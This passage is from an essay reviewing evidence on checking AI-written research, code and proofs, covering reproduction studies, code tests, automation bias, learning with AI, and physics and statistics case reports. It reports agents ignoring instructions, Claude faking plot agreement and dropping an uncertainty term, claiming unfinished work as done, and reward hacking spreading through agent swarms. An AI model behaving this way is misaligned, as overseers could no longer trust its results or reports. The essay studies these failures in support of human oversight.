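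The difference from Epoch AI's study may come from the task. Epoch AI's agents had to beat a number, and rerunning an experiment could help them do it by chance. An agent that has to satisfy a reviewer can't gain much from rerunning one. This is only a guess, because the models and instructions also differed and two papers are a very small sample.

The main faults in these papers were clear from the text, at least to people who had spent months on the same question, and reading the code would have added little to the case for rejecting them. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But Kirgis and colleagues have published most of the material for others to judge, and a second run of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the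 same problems.

### Instructions and reviews that agents ignored

The agents in this study also broke explicit rules. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them, and one agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. So if the botanist wants to replace reading with a standing instruction not to drop rows silently, something also has to check that the agent obeys it. This check seems to matter more the longer a project runs, because the agents drifted further from their instructions as the days went on.

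AI reviewers also commented on each of the agents' drafts. Across fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the tools, because it had recommended accepting early drafts.

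The check did reject bad papers, but the rejections didn't lead to better ones. Checks make a long project more reliable only if someone corrects the errors they catch, and these agents mostly reworded the errors instead of fixing them. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that both papers were bad, so the reviewing tool might reject everything.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's ordinary work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, which they graded by the standards they apply to people. That round covered six models and 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

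A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model's work can go unread.

### When the methods section is the specification

All these agents had open-ended goals. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues gave agents a much tighter specification, the methods described in published papers. They chose 48 economics and political science papers whose results others had already reproduced with the original code. The agents had to produce the same results from the description and the data, without that code.

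The test worked as follows:

1. A language model extracted the methods from the paper and left out every result.
2. The researchers emptied the paper's tables, keeping only the labels.
3. An agent wrote a program to fill in each table from the original data.
4. Ordinary software compared the new numbers with the published ones, cell by cell.
5. Another agent looked for the cause of each large discrepancy.

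The agents couldn't see the papers, because in early trials they had often copied the answers. Kohler and colleagues also scanned the programs for numbers that an agent had typed in rather than calculated. The scan is a small example of checking without close reading, since a program did most of it and people looked only at suspicious cases.

The agents mainly had to reproduce regression coefficients, which measure how strongly one quantity is associated with another. Depending on the model and the software around it, between 78% and 91% of the agents' coefficients had the right sign. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right 68% of the time. The best combination, GPT-5.4 with the OpenCode program, produced more than 80% of its coefficients within the published margin of error and 43% within 2% of the published value. These percentages exclude the coefficients that an agent failed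 to produce, about 18% on average.

Most of the discrepancies came from the papers. The largest group arose where a paper's description was incomplete or contradicted its own code, and the second largest came from mistakes by the agents. In one case, the data recorded political parties as numbers, but the paper didn't specify which number meant Democrat. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, assumed 100, while GPT-5.4 with OpenCode correctly assumed 200. Another paper reported an F-statistic, a measure used in testing a model, without specifying which of several versions it was. One agent used its software package's default, and another worked out which version the paper must have used.

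When an agent guesses a missing detail correctly, no discrepancy appears, so some agents had fewer discrepancies of this kind although all of them worked from the same incomplete descriptions. A language model also assigned the causes, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the general finding counts against step 4 of the argument, the claim that a request settles everything that could change the conclusion. Experts wrote these descriptions for other experts and published them in journals, yet the descriptions left out details that changed the results. The original programs averaged 5,324 lines. A methods section can hardly settle everything in a program of that length, and a request typed to an agent in a few minutes will usually settle less.

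Kohler and colleagues also ran two of the systems three times on each of 20 papers. The overall grade for a table seldom changed by more than one letter, but in any two runs, about half of the coefficients differed by more than the published margin of error. Someone who ran the agent once would have no way of knowing that the same request, data and model could give such different numbers. Running it several times and comparing the answers is an easy way to discover that a request leaves something unspecified. The comparison can't show which answer is right, though, and the answers will agree if every run makes the same wrong assumption.

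People leave plenty of faults in unread detail too. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a model rerun the calculations in 4,452 sets of code and data from five economics journals. It flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). Many of these discrepancies may be trivial. Still, nobody was going to read thousands of sets of code and data by hand, so the realistic alternative to using a model was to leave them unread.

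### Code that passes its tests

When programmers stop reading code, they usually rely on tests instead. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has studied whether code that passes tests is also acceptable to a project's maintainers. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), it gave 18 real tasks from large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to merge into the projects. It lacked its own tests or documentation, or its quality was too low.

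That model is long out of date. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covered agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 and used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after the study adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

Maintainers can reject code that gives correct answers, because they also care whether other people can understand and extend it. This matters much less for a script that a botanist will run once. These studies show that the tests covered only part of what the maintainers wanted, and that somebody had to look at the code to check the rest. They don't show that half of all code that passes its tests gives wrong answers.

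Ordinary tests often miss security flaws, because a program can do everything its users ask and still be open to attack. Cryptographers have a similar problem with compilers, which can preserve a program's output while removing its protections against attack. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) scored function and security separately on 200 feature requests from real projects. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions 61% of the time, but only 10.5% of its solutions were secure. The requests were chosen because human programmers had once introduced a vulnerability when implementing them, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary work.

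A few researchers have tested language models as compilers by asking them to turn source code into assembly. *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* (2025) found that models had the basic ability but seldom succeeded, though better prompts, larger models and step-by-step reasoning helped a lot. *LEGO-Compiler* (2025) did much better by splitting a program into small blocks, translating each one, and testing the results so that the model could correct its mistakes. Its translations were correct for over 99% of the programs in one set and 97.9% in another.

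A failure rate of 2.1% is impressive for a language model but far too high for a compiler. It is about ten thousand times the rate at which the newest version of LLVM in the Csmith tests mistranslated random programs. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the programs were different and some of the model's failures were probably obvious. When a model compiles code, an ordinary compiler can supply the right answer for comparison, but most research has no equivalent.

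### Cheating that spreads

Most of these experiments tested agents that worked alone or under one lead agent. In larger groups, agents may also learn from each other how to get past a check. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered the plans in advance, which guards against selective reporting like that which Luo and colleagues found in their two systems.

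Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, so seeing it may have been enough to give the agents the idea. The cheating also carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Tests are therefore a weaker substitute for reading when agents work in a team than when one works alone. A researcher might plant errors in a single agent's work, find that the tests catch 95% of them, and decide that the rest of the work can go unread. But in a team, other agents can copy a cheat that gets past the tests, and more of the team's errors may then be of the kind that the tests miss. The tests would then catch less than 95% of the team's errors.

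Agreement between agents would also be weaker evidence that a result is correct, because agents that have watched each other cheat may well go wrong in the same way. Agreement would be a better check if the researcher ran the agents without access to each other's work and hid the results of some tests from all of them.

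## Experiments on people who review or learn with AI

The rule for when reading is worthwhile depends partly on d, the chance that a reader catches an error that the other checks missed. The worked example used 0.6 for illustration, but recent experiments mostly suggest a lower figure. A reader also needs some understanding of the work to catch any errors, so what people learn while AI does the work for them also matters.

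### How many errors readers catch

A programmer can read an *assertion* instead of a whole program. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of the program's result and raises an error if it isn't. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, a series of short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

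The gap in accuracy was widest on a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion was:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Here `ret` is the function's answer. If the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the assertion keeps both 1s from the first list and so requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of the people who saw the assertion realised it was wrong, although trying this example would have exposed the error.

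Readers with these detection rates would improve a batch of assertions only a little. If 25 out of 100 were wrong, the readers would reject about 12 of those, along with about 20 of the 75 correct ones. About 19% of the assertions they accepted would be wrong, compared with 25% of the original batch. The rule for when reading is worthwhile ignores the time lost to false alarms, so it somewhat overstates the value of reading. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends scoring people both on catching errors and on leaving correct output alone, since someone who rejects everything catches every error.

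*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 288 researchers, divided into 103 teams, checked published social science. Each team had up to seven hours with a paper, its data and its code. The organisers already knew of errors in the code, such as wrongly merged datasets, and counted an error as major if it could affect the claims being tested.

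| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-led teams had to work entirely through ChatGPT and could not read the paper or code themselves. Their results mostly reflect the limits of GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, and current models would probably do much better. The AI-assisted teams are more interesting because they could both read everything and use ChatGPT, yet they found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI. The experiment doesn't show why. Perhaps writing prompts took time away from reading, or a reassuring answer from ChatGPT made people stop looking for errors.

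Outside experiments, many reviewers never open the code, and d is zero for code that nobody opens. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. An AI reviewer reported a fault in one paper's code that, if real, made the paper's core data wrong. The scientist assessing that review commented that a "Human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out".

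Even a careful reader of one analysis can't tell from it that an equally defensible analysis came out differently. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned opposing personas analysed the same data and got different results. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields then judged summaries of the methods in 40 of these analyses, without knowing that AI had produced them. For 31 of the 40, at least two of the three reviewers found no major error. They may well have been right, because each analysis could be defensible by itself.

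People who know the subject can also catch errors without reading code. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that a person ran with a team of agents. The person caught 12% of the specialist agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26% in the third. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. The agents also corrected the person, who once gave them the wrong data folder and once gave them a value off by a factor of ten.

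The evidence on proofs comes from audits, not experiments. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. No confirmed, substantive error in a main result had survived, but some assessments went much deeper than others. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the AI-based checking tool OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of them, though the main conclusions still held. Neither audit gives a detection rate, because the total number of mistakes is unknown.

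### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines two kinds of error that result from it. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a botanist publishes the wrong slope because an agent reported it. An error of omission is missing a problem that the machine didn't flag, as when the botanist never counts the rows because the agent gave no warning. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey explained automation bias in 2010 as a problem of how people allocate their attention.

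That explanation fits an experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. Participants labelled data with suggestions from an AI system, and they corrected its mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. People who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer mistakes. Warnings may not help much. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers rigged ChatGPT to recommend MD5, an outdated and insecure method of scrambling data, to 76 people. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame the participants' reliance on ChatGPT's advice.

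Automation bias may be weaker among experts doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did realistic tasks. A scientist checking an agent's analysis is more like those experts, but may also be hoping for a particular answer.

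Some people are biased against AI instead. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two repairs for each of four real security flaws. Language models had written all the repairs, but after each choice the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two. Some participants then switched to the supposedly human repair, although most ignored the information. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), reviewers spent longer on code labelled as AI-generated but didn't scrutinise it differently.

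Kaufman and colleagues give two possible reasons for the poor performance on assertions. People may be inclined to accept AI output (automation bias), and finding a flaw in a logical statement may be harder than confirming a correct one. Their experiment can't show how much each contributed, because it included no assertions that people had written.

In the same experiment, explaining an assertion in plain English didn't improve accuracy overall. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to more mistakes than complete ones. They also made people more confident than having no explanation did (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an earlier study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

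Explanations help when they make the answer easy to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that points reviewers of court cases to the relevant passages in the files. The tool raised their accuracy by 6% and cut their review time by over 25%. By the same logic, if an agent lists the rows it dropped, the botanist can check them in seconds. A paragraph on why a straight line suits the data would make the slope more convincing but no easier to check.

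The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. Kaufman and colleagues didn't vary the time available, but in their study, programmers who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one.

People may also check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. They propose that AI companies have independent auditors question staff about selected pieces of work. The staff would have to explain the work without AI, and development of that piece would stop if they couldn't.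 These audits would reveal whether anyone understood the work, but nobody has yet shown that they would catch more errors.

### Learning a library with and without AI

In a 2026 study at Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested whether people still learn when AI helps them program. They recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They gave a randomly chosen half a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that kept printing while other functions ran, and then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

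According to Anthropic's summary, the developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the gap was large and unlikely to be due to chance. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, too small a difference to show that AI saved time. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

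The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill closest to what someone needs to catch errors in AI-written code. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they had to resolve those errors themselves.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

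| Use of AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

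Only two people let AI write their code and then asked about it, too few to show that this approach works. Everyone also chose their own approach, and those who wanted to understand Trio were probably more likely to ask questions and might have scored well anyway. Researchers would have to assign the approaches at random to find out whether asking questions afterwards helps. People who retyped the assistant's code learned no more than people who pasted it, which suggests that thinking mattered more than typing.

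The participants also had little reason to learn. They received a flat fee and instructions to finish quickly, and they may never have needed Trio again. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because agents leave people less to do. That is plausible, but their trial tested only a chat assistant.

Two other studies had similar results. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training, who could do data science tasks with AI but not after they lost access to it. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described accepting AI-written code with little checking early in a project and later being unable to repair it, which made them rely on AI even more. One student who was stuck and short of time tried a different AI model. The study relies on the students' own accounts and has no comparison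 group, but it covers a longer period of work than an hour with Trio.

### Papers written without AI

Doctoral students traditionally spend years working through technical arguments, and so learn which approaches are promising and when a proof is going wrong. In their Amazon Science essay, Kearns and Roth worry that AI now does this work. They propose that junior researchers write papers "the old-fashioned way", even when AI would be faster, much as children learn arithmetic without calculators. Students might learn to work with AI in a separate track. Kearns and Roth's argument is partly practical, since researchers who use AI to write proofs have to recognise the wrong ones.

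One reply is that each new layer of programming made some skill less necessary. Few people would now insist that a biologist write a program in assembly before using Python. Shen and Tamkin partly agree. They expect remembering function syntax to matter less than designing systems, and they left code-writing questions out of their quiz. Developers also report gains that a quiz on old skills wouldn't measure. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI newly enabled them to do. About 37% described work they couldn't do before, and 12% described new kinds of work, centred on building for AI agents and directing them.

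The reply holds for skills that the lower layer performs reliably, as compilers do. As long as AI-written work contains many errors that other checks miss, science will need far more people who can read it than programming needed people who could read assembly. If the errors become rare, or the checks become good enough, most of the practical case for papers without AI disappears, though the value of understanding mathematics for its own sake would remain.

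But Kearns and Roth also assume that doing the work unaided teaches people to spot errors in it. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or experience with assertions made people better at judging assertions. Most of their participants had one to ten years of experience, so the result may not hold for people with several decades. Still, it suggests that years of writing code don't automatically make someone a good reviewer.

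Practice at finding errors might be a more direct form of training. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. Whenever the AI wrote a correct program, the system tried to plant a small bug in it before the student saw it. Students were more likely to fix a planted bug by editing the code, and to succeed on the next attempt, than when their own prompt had led to a faulty program. Tests showed them that the code was failing, so they practised locating bugs, not noticing that they were there. The researchers didn't measure whether the skill lasted. Supervisors could make the exercise harder by giving students AI-written proofs, some with planted errors, without saying which.

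A rule against AI would be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Doctoral students would have much stronger reasons to break the rule. Kearns and Roth themselves used AI to write a 50-page paper in three weeks, when it would normally have taken months, and a student who works without AI has to compete for jobs with people who work that fast.

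An hour-long trial can't show what happens to expertise over years. People who delegate at first may catch up once they need a skill, or small gaps may add up until they can no longer tell a good proof from a bad one. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses data from a longer period and finds that newer cohorts practise an elite skill differently from earlier ones, in a way consistent with help from AI, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the change. A trial that followed students through a doctorate would be more convincing, but the models they started with would be obsolete by the end. A graduate programme could get some evidence sooner by randomly choosing which students write their first paper without AI, then testing all of them a year later on proofs with planted errors.

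## Case reports from researchers who worked through prompts

In December 2025 Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 on a research problem much as he would have supervised a second-year doctoral student. He directed the work entirely through written prompts. His essay *Vibe physics*, which Anthropic published on its website in March 2026, describes Claude's mistakes and how he found them.

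### A draft in three days

Schwartz could not edit Claude's files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in calculations by GPT and Gemini if those models had also worked only from text prompts. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, so that he could check every step. He first asked the leading models for the whole paper in one prompt, and they all failed.

The problem concerned the *C-parameter*, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from a collision between an electron and a positron. It is 0 if the particles fly out along a single line and 1 if they spread evenly in all directions. For three massless particles it is

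C = 6(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) / (x₁x₂x₃)

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the particles' energies, scaled to add up to 2. C is largest when the energies are equal, so that each x is 2/3 and C is 3/4. Going above 3/4 takes at least four particles. The simplest approximation includes only three, so its predicted curve drops suddenly to zero at that point. The next approximation allows a fourth, but it contains logarithms that grow without limit just above 3/4. Schwartz wanted to add up the troublesome terms from every level of approximation, which should give a smooth and finite curve.

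Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each proposed a plan, and the merged version had 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude kept notes on each task in a file to look up earlier results. It got through the stages in about two and a half hours, although it once reported being ready for the next stage after doing only 7 of 14 tasks. By the end of the third day it had written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The plots agreed with EVENT2, an older program that simulates particle collisions.

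Schwartz then read the draft and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match, without finding the errors behind the mismatch. Agreement with a simulation is good evidence only if nobody has tuned the calculation to produce it, and here Claude both ran the comparison and could change the calculation.

A later plot was worse. Schwartz asked for a band around the curve showing how far off the prediction might be, based on three sources of uncertainty. Claude dropped one source because it made the band too wide, then altered the curve because it wasn't smooth enough. The correct plot in the finished paper looks similar to the fake one, so a reader who saw only the fake plot would have had little reason to object.

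The formula on which the rest of the paper depended was also wrong. It splits the calculation into separate parts for the original collision, the jets (narrow sprays of particles) and the low-energy particles around them. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked so natural that Schwartz missed the mistake at first, and he needed hours to confirm it. He then told Claude it had to derive a new function for the jets, and Claude corrected the formula and redid the calculations that used it.

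### What exposed each fault

Schwartz's essay makes it possible to match most of the faults with whatever exposed them:

| Fault | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Claude skipped half the tasks in a stage | Schwartz noticed that they were missing |
| Formulas in the draft differed from Claude's notes | Claude, when told to compare the draft with each file |
| Claude adjusted parameters to make plots match | Schwartz's reading and his questions about a suspicious term |
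| The uncertainty band left out a term | Schwartz, after Claude's own checks had stopped finding errors |
| The central formula was wrong | Schwartz, after hours of work |
| Claude asserted the effect of low-energy particles without deriving it, and got it wrong | Claude, when told to start again from scratch |
| Equations and code contained various bugs | Standard physics checks, which Schwartz had to name |
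| A few calculations lacked some terms | Schwartz, after Claude, GPT and Gemini had all missed them |

One of the standard checks relies on an energy scale that physicists choose for convenience. Each part of the calculation depends on this scale, but the final prediction must not, so the dependence has to cancel. If γ measures how strongly each part depends on the scale, then

γ(collision) = γ(jets) + γ(low-energy particles)

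In the finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*, Schwartz (2026) reports that the three quantities contain ln 3 with coefficients −2, −4 and 2, times a common factor. These balance, because −2 = −4 + 2. A wrong ln 3 term in one part would upset the balance unless another error cancelled it. A second check is to expand the new formula and compare it with results physicists already trust. The corrected formula reproduces the logarithms Catani and Webber derived in 1997 and fits EVENT2's output.

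Claude could carry out each check in about five minutes, whereas a student who didn't know how might have taken two weeks. But Claude couldn't identify which checks to run. It also wrote documents meant to verify its formulas and filled them with coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. Schwartz learned to keep asking it to check again until it found nothing new, because it tended to stop after finding one error. Even repeated checking didn't expose the fake uncertainty band.

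Having other models check the work helped more. Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation in more detail than the paper needed, then gave the calculations to GPT and Gemini. The models caught one another's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. Schwartz took agreement among all three as a good sign, but in a few cases he found that all three had missed the same terms. For instance, none of them could correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinities, which left a stray log(4π). In the Csmith tests, by contrast, unrelated compilers never produced the same wrong output. Models from different companies may make some of the same errors because they learn from much of the same text.

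The corrected paper took two weeks. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him one to two years with a student, or three to five months alone. He says AI accelerated his research tenfold, which is near the top of the range implied by his estimate for working alone. He also reports that supervision took 51,248 messages, 110 drafts and 50 to 60 hours of his time. That time included checking every step, so he got most of the benefit of AI while still reading the detail.

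Natelson (2026), also a physicist, replies in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* that Schwartz is "not exactly unbiased", since the essay appeared on Anthropic's website and recommends buying a subscription. He adds that a colleague found these tools much less effective on problems that few people had explored. A reader of the post asked how many problems Schwartz had tried before finding one that worked. Schwartz describes choosing this one deliberately, but a single success can't show how often the method works. Schwartz's account of the faults is more convincing than his estimate of the time saved, because he had an incentive to make Claude look good and still reported that it faked results.

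### A long paper from a short outline

In the Amazon Science essay that compared AI tools with compilers, Kearns and Roth describe working in a similar way in the summer of 2025. They sketched definitions and arguments in ordinary mathematical English, and an AI system turned these into formal statements and proofs. They don't name the resulting 50-page paper, but *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) solves the problem they describe.

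The problem involves a chain of simple statistical learners. Each one sees only some columns of a dataset and the previous learner's prediction, then predicts a quantity y and passes its prediction on. Kearns and colleagues ask when a learner at the end of the chain can predict y as well as one that sees every column.

It isn't enough for the chain to cover each column once. Suppose y is exactly x₁ + x₂, but x₁ alone contains no information about y. A learner that sees only x₁ can do no better than predict the average every time, so its prediction gives the next learner no information about x₁. The second learner then has only x₂ and can't predict y exactly.

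The main theorem is that repetition solves this. If every M consecutive learners together see all the columns, the last learner in a chain of length D has an extra error of at most a constant times M/√D. The researchers gave the AI the central idea of the proof. Errors never grow along the chain, so a long chain must contain a stretch where they hardly change. The learners in that stretch make almost the same predictions, so each does nearly as well as if it had seen the others' columns.

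The AI supplied the missing steps and proved a lemma (a smaller result used to prove a theorem) that Kearns and Roth hadn't known and that simplified their argument. This division of labour resembles high-level programming, except that they had to check the AI's output for errors. An expert who spots an error can often get the AI to fix it, but building on an uncorrected error often leads to a dead end.

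Kearns and Roth's estimate that about three-quarters of the proofs were correct is an impression. They give no count of proofs and don't say how hard the failed ones were. Newer models probably do better. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that by August 2026 Claude Fable had found a higher-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous statement about polynomials. Successes like this don't give an error rate either, because companies don't announce failed proofs.

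Kearns and Roth had no older proof to compare with the AI's, so they had to judge the arguments themselves. A year later, *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) improved the theorem's bound from M/√D to M²/D. If M is 10 and D is 10,000, the old bound is 0.1 and the new one is 0.01, ignoring constants. For long chains the new bound implies the old one, so a correct proof of the new bound also confirms the original theorem, to the extent that it doesn't reuse the original argument. Most theorems never get this kind of confirmation, and it comes too late to help someone decide whether to publish.

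### Running a regression and explaining it

Political scientist Tom Pepinsky reports in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* that Claude Code cleaned data and ran statistical analyses faster and better than he could. If he didn't specify a statistical model, it guessed which to use, usually correctly. But in several tests it misinterpreted basic regression results in ways that seemed designed to be interesting, as if to tell him what he wanted to hear. He recommends using agents for tasks that follow rules, but not for arguments or interpretations.

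Pepinsky says he could have a draft article in ten minutes from only a dataset and its codebook, and that the statistics would probably be correct but the conclusions probably wrong. He had already seen at least half a dozen AI-written papers at the *Journal of East Asian Studies*, all with basic problems of interpretation.

If Pepinsky is right about where the errors are, social scientists could leave much of the code unread and concentrate on the text, where an expert can see the faults. But he gives no error counts, and he also worries about the work that goes unseen. An agent might try several analyses and report the one the author seems to want, and the author "might not even know what it has done". The published text would then contain no misinterpretation for an expert to notice. Schwartz's uncertainty band was a fault of this kind, and in the controlled tests of AI-run research, an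 auditor could rarely find such faults from the paper alone.

### Eight programs and their references

Schwartz, Kearns and Roth were after new results. Most of the people in OpenAI's July 2026 field report wanted agents to reproduce old ones. Li and colleagues collected eight projects in scientific software, mostly for biology, in which the agents' work had to agree with something outside it:

| Project | What the agents did | Main reference | Reported result |
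|---|---|---|---|
| MHCflurry | Moved neural networks to a newer software library | The old version's predictions | Agreement within small tolerances |
| rustar-aligner | Rewrote the STAR aligner in the language Rust | STAR's output | 99.815% agreement on single-end reads |
| RustQC | Combined 15 quality-control tools into one program | The original tools' output | Equivalent numbers, over 60 times faster |
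| HelixForge | Moved the insertion of test mutations to graphics processors | Requested mutations and an older program | Every mutation reproduced, about 60 times faster |
| hifiasm | Sped up a program that assembles genomes | The order of DNA fragments in simulated genomes | 14.7% less time on human data |
| cyvcf2 | Modernised how a library is built and released | Existing tests written by people | Accepted by the maintainers |
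| bayesm | Rewrote a statistics package and extended it | The original package, then simulated data | At least 2.3 times faster; extensions faulty at first |
| HI.SIM | Sped up a simulator of DNA sequencing | Byte-for-byte identical output | 31% less time |

MHCflurry predicts which protein fragments cells are likely to display to the immune system's T cells. It depended on an ageing neural-network library that people had repeatedly tried and failed to replace. Between late January and mid-March 2026, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex took turns writing and reviewing a new version, while the people in charge set the acceptance criteria and kept questioning the results.

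The new version could load the trained networks from the old one unchanged, so any difference in a prediction had to come from the new code and not from retraining. On 315 combinations of immune-system genes and protein fragments, the old and new predictions agreed closely. Getting them to agree was slow because the two libraries had different default settings, such as how a network treats the edges of its input. Two networks could look identical in the code and still give different answers. Comparing predictions exposed these differences, which someone reading the code would have had to know both libraries' defaults to notice.

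STAR matches fragments of RNA, called reads, to places in a genome. Thousands of analyses depend on it, but its active development seems to have stopped. Agents rewrote its code, more than 20,000 lines, in Rust. On 10,000 yeast reads, the new program agreed with STAR on 99.815% of single-end reads and 99.883% of paired-end reads, not counting cases where STAR chooses at random between equally good places. Neither program placed a read that the other failed to place.

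Reaching that level took more than repeating the test. The agents stalled at about 90% agreement because several bugs overlapped. Fixing one made the overall score worse, so the agent undid the fix. The team then let the agent add print statements to STAR, followed single reads through both programs, and found the step where they diverged. One of the bugs was a `>=` where STAR has `>`, which changed the result only occasionally. The original program gave the team both correct answers to compare against and code they could inspect.

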